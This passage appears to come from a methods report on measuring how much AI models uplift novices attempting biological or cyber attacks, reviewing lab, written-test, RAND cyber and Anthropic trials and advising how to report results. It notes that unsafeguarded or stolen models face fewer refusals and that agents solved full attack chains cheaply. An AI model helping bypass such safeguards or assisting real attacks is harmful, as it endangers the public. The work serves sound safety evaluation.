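Experts also took some of the tests without AI, which makes it possible to calculate gap closure for two of them.

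| Test (scores out of 100) | Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Experts without AI | Gap closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1 | 27.7 | 22.2 | 132% |
| Human pathogens | 10.4 | 41.3 | 31.0 | 150% |

On a third test, in molecular biology, the experts outscored the novices with AI, 32.5 to 25.3. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. With more time they might have scored higher, which would widen the gap and lower these percentages.

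One long problem showed no uplift. People without AI scored 58.2 and people with it scored 53.4, a difference that chance could explain. All of them had received the scientific paper that the problem was based on, so they didn't have to find it. Mistakes in the instructions and refusals by the models also affected this result. Even so, if the information pack for the simulated plant contains the key document, the exercise may miss much of what AI would have contributed.

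### Laboratory work

Hong and colleagues used AI models of about the same generation, without the safety filters that normally block some answers. Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together served as a harmless proxy for making a virus.

The main outcome was completing the three central tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79 (interval 0.24 to 2.62), so AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

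The 1.42 figure comes from a statistical model that combined all five tasks, an analysis the researchers chose after seeing the results. It suggests AI probably helped, though the uncertainty interval includes no effect. More people in the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell culture task, which involved keeping cells alive and growing, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without.

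In the Los Alamos pilot reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ten employees attempted a three-day procedure with bacteria, five with AI and five without. If AI made no difference, a first-attempt gap between the groups at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance about half the time. Participants who failed could try again, and in the end four people with AI and three without finished the procedure. A final chemical test confirmed the product for three people with AI and two without.

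Experts at Los Alamos also helped people who got stuck, for example with writing another prompt. This made sense in a pilot meant to find problems with the procedure, but in a full exercise it would be leakage.

### Why AI helped more on paper

The results of the two larger biology trials, 4.16 and 1.42, differ less than they appear to, because the first is an odds ratio and the second is a ratio of success rates. As a ratio of success rates, the result for written problems is about 3.5, with an interval of roughly 2.4 to 5.3. This interval slightly overlaps the laboratory trial's interval of 0.74 to 2.62. A ratio of success rates also has less room to rise when many people succeed without AI. In the cell culture task, even a perfect success rate with AI would have given a ratio of only 1.8.

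A real difference still seems likely, and it is hard to attribute to the models because the two trials used much the same ones. One probable reason is that in a written test, an expert has already identified the problem and described it in the right terms, so a novice can paste it into a chat window. In a laboratory, the novice has to notice that something is wrong and then describe it. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what follow-up questions to ask and may not recognise an incorrect answer.

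Practical work also depends on things the AI may not see. In early sessions at Los Alamos, a version of ChatGPT with video and voice told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a picture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

However, tacit knowledge was not always the obstacle. The researchers had expected cell culture to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the participants managed it without AI. People with AI had more trouble with a task that required choosing the right DNA fragments and materials, partly because the models often got these wrong. Organisers therefore shouldn't assume that AI can supply everything in textbooks and nothing else.

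Such errors probably reflect mid-2025 models. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a 2026 model that scored higher than any human expert on each of the report's knowledge tests. Better answers may help less with handling equipment, and no public trial appears to have repeated the laboratory test with 2026 models. Teams attack the simulated plant through a computer, so cybersecurity may be a better guide to how quickly that exercise's results will become outdated.

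### The cyber trial

RAND ran its randomised trial for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. Half the participants had AI chatbots, and everyone attempted challenges that included three complete attack chains. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

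The difference between 18 and 5 points is weak evidence that novices gain more. If half of the participants were novices, each arm would have had about 39 of them, and the margin of error on the 18 points could be as large as ±22 points.

By April 2026, a month before RAND published these results, the newer agents mentioned earlier could already solve every challenge. RAND tested Claude Code, which can run programs and act on the results, with two Claude models. The test cost under $20 in total, the prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and a person intervened only when a process hung. So the trial's findings about chatbots no longer showed what a novice could achieve.

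Morris reports in *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* that Google's threat analysts see attackers moving from chatbots used for single tasks to agents that need little supervision. An exercise that gives its teams only a chatbot may therefore underestimate the uplift available to attackers.

The challenges were easier than real attacks in one important way, because nobody was defending the systems. A high score on the simulated plant therefore shows that a team could produce the effect if nobody intervened. RAND recommends that future tests include active defenders.

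### Trials with 2026 models

Anthropic reports trials of newer models in its system cards, which describe each model's abilities and risks. For Claude Mythos Preview, it asked biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons or defence to write a complete laboratory protocol in 16 hours. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail.

| Who wrote the protocol | People or AI runs | Average critical failures |
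|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview also did significantly better than six others who had only the internet. But nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures. Anthropic adds that even a perfect protocol would be difficult to carry out.

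The model was less useful for judging ideas. In a second trial, ten biologists planned harmful scenarios, and graders noticed that the model sometimes developed an unworkable idea without challenging it. A specialist might drop such an idea, but someone from another field could pursue it for days.

Anthropic came close to comparing stripped teams with full ones in a test of Claude Mythos 5, though the task was beneficial. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams outperformed all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility.

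Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1 with two specialist and three generalist teams. This time the specialists did slightly better, though graders couldn't reliably tell which teams had written which plans. However, the specialists noticed a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had not mentioned.

These exercises compare the four-arm design's S1 and F1, the stripped and full teams that both have AI. They suggest that specialist knowledge added little once everyone had the model, but they can't show that AI closed a gap, because no team worked without it. Seven of the nine participants in the second exercise said the task would have been impossible without the model, but there was no measured baseline to test this against. With only six teams, generalist teams would also take the top two places one time in five if specialist knowledge made no difference.

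Microbiologists are also much closer to plant disease than network specialists are to process engineering. Few attackers would have an AI expert to help them, and Anthropic says that getting the best scientific work out of its models still takes substantial expertise in both science and AI.

Another trial of Mythos 5 did combine fields. Five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user, planned a harmful scenario, and every plan had critical gaps. No team had a member removed, so the trial doesn't show whether AI could have replaced one.

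All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the models. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, agrees with the company that the model probably can't replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. But it objects that this judgement depends on a few experts and subjective grading, and that no outside body has checked it.

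### Testing the AI by itself

In several of these trials, AI alone did at least as well as people using it. On the molecular biology test in Zhang and colleagues' trial, the best model scored 49.2 by itself, while novices with AI scored 25.3. Most participants tried to check the AI's answers, and those who deferred to it more tended to do better. The comparison is a little unfair to the novices, who couldn't know in advance which model would score highest.

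People scored 27.8 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, while the best model alone scored 21.1. A few participants had found some of the questions online, so the higher score may not reflect a real advantage.

On the simulated plant, the network specialists score 30 without AI and 55 with it. How to interpret these scores depends partly on the AI's own score.

| AI alone | What the result suggests |
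|---|---|
| 20 | The specialists and the AI each contribute something the other lacks |
| 55 | The specialists may be adding nothing |
| 70 | The specialists are making the AI's work worse |

In the last case, an uplift of 25 points understates the danger, because attackers can learn not to interfere with the AI. For a safety decision, the organisers should also report the 40-point difference between 70 and 30, which is 80% of the gap between 30 and the full team's 80.

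Agents may increasingly do the work of the field a team lacks, instead of explaining it to the team. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could choose and run specialised biology software, which normally takes expertise. All seven models could identify suitable tools for a given function, but they did worse when a question described a realistic project. They could also run software in two case studies, though most did so inconsistently, often because they mishandled data.

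The same study varied how much biology the prompts contained, to imitate users with different levels of knowledge. More detail helped on some tasks, but not reliably. Organisers of the plant exercise could do the same by running the AI once with prompts from a network specialist and once with prompts from a process engineer. If the scores are similar, knowing the field does little to improve the instructions a person gives an agent.

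The AI-only arm also needs a realistic computing budget. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that agents performed better on two simulated networks, one of them industrial, as they used more computing power. Each tenfold increase in computing power improved performance by roughly the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. Organisers should state the budget and try a much larger one in at least a few runs.

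Evaluators should also reset the simulator after each run, because RAND saw one model save time by using what another model had left on the target system. If a task involves physical work, someone from neither field can carry out the AI's instructions exactly as given.

### How real attackers differ from participants

Some real attackers would recruit the expert they lack, and a stripped-team result matters less for them. Suppose a full team has a 40% chance of completing the attack, and AI raises a stripped team's chance from 5% to 20%. If one group in five can recruit the expert, AI raises the average success rate from 12% to 24%. If four in five can, it raises the rate only from 33% to 36%. This calculation ignores any help that AI gives to full teams. But an expert may refuse or go to the police, so groups that can't safely recruit one are an important part of the threat.

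Attackers may also have more time than participants, so the measured uplift could be too low or too high. On most of the written biology tests, people with AI kept improving while people without it hardly did, so more time would probably have increased the uplift. At Los Alamos, however, the people without AI partly caught up on the second attempt. Organisers can record scores at several points and let a few teams in each arm continue past the deadline.

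A real attacker's motivation is harder to imitate in an exercise. RAND found that novices' uplift was largest on the first questions of each chain, and suggests that AI gave them some mixture of basic skills and the will to continue. A determined attacker already has the will to continue, so that part of the uplift may not carry over. A bonus for finishing is worth paying because it would make participants in both arms more persistent.

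Refusals also affect how far a result carries over. In RAND's trial, the model refused at least one request from half of the participants with AI, and 40% of those participants needed at least three follow-ups. By contrast, about 90% of the participants with AI in the written biology trial gave no sign that safeguards had caused them difficulty. Attackers who steal a model or use one without safeguards would face fewer refusals than RAND's participants. Anthropic therefore removes the safeguards from the models it uses in its trials, but it has found that these versions sometimes still withhold some help and may have worse weaknesses in other areas than the released model. If there are enough teams, it is best to test the released version as well and report the two results separately.

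Participants may choose problems because they find them interesting, as the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment did. In the laboratory trial, people could choose which tasks to attempt, and more of those with AI started each one. Organisers should count everyone they assigned to each arm, because counting only the people who tried can give the wrong answer. Suppose 40 of 100 people without AI start a task and 10 succeed, while 60 of 100 with AI start it and 12 succeed. The success rate among those who started falls from 25% to 20%, although AI produced two more successes.

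Giving every team the same target avoids the problem but creates another, because real attackers can choose whichever project AI helps with most. Testing two or three different targets would show how much the results depend on the target.

A more basic objection is that novices are the wrong people to study. Partly skilled people can ask an AI better questions and catch more of its errors, so they may become dangerous before novices do. Aum Shinrikyo, the group behind the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology. On the other hand, novices far outnumber specialists, so even a small chance of success for each novice could matter.

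The evidence is mixed on whether novices or experts gain more from AI. RAND estimates that novices gain more. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports the opposite from a hacking competition with 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. The organisers did not assign AI at random, so the teams that used it may have differed from the rest in other ways. The IG Group experiment suggests that people in neighbouring fields can make better use of AI than complete outsiders.

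Asking people how much AI helped them isn't enough to measure how much it did. Several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic concluded that it helped most where the user knew least. One of them warned that this might be because people can't see the AI's mistakes outside their own field.

The objection applies less to a stripped-team exercise, because its members are already skilled in one of the two fields. Recruiting participants from two bands of knowledge distance would also cover attackers who know a little about the other field.

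### How to word the findings

Before the exercise, the organisers should decide how much uplift would matter for the safety decision. If they choose 10 points on the plant, for example, they can compare the 95% interval with that threshold to decide what they can conclude. Whatever the result, the report should name the model version, its safeguards, the time allowed and the participants' backgrounds.

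Suppose an exercise finds an uplift of 25 points, with an interval of 12 to 38. The organisers can report that network specialists with no training in process engineering scored 25 points higher with the model than without it. If the gain came from the process steps, they can add that AI supplied some of the missing expertise. They can't say that the model enables such people to attack a real plant, which has defenders and may behave differently from the simulator.

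Reports of the biology trials can claim more than the evidence supports. Zhang and colleagues have good evidence that AI helps novices solve written problems, but they also suggest that it may be lowering the barrier of tacit knowledge, which written problems hardly test. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) presents its pilot as showing ways AI can improve novices' skills, but "may improve" would be more accurate because the pilot had only ten participants.

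For a null result, the whole interval has to lie below 10 points, for example from −6 to 8. The organisers could then write, "For participants like these, the average uplift from this model was probably less than 10 points." They should not write that the model is safe or that attackers gain nothing from it, because an average can hide one exceptional team. If the interval were 2 to 8, they should say that AI did help, but by less than the amount they had decided would matter.

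An inconclusive result has an interval that includes both no effect and an uplift large enough to matter, such as −10 to 30 points. The organisers should write that the exercise could not determine whether AI made no difference or raised scores by as much as 30 points. "We found no significant uplift" would be true, but many readers would take it to mean that AI gave no uplift.

The same result can be null for one decision and inconclusive for another. In the laboratory trial, AI multiplied novices' success on a typical task by an estimated 1.42, with an upper limit of 2.62. This is evidence against a fivefold increase, but it doesn't rule out a doubling. An organisation that would add safeguards if AI doubled the success rate should call the result inconclusive, and either run a larger trial or add the safeguards while it waits for better evidence.
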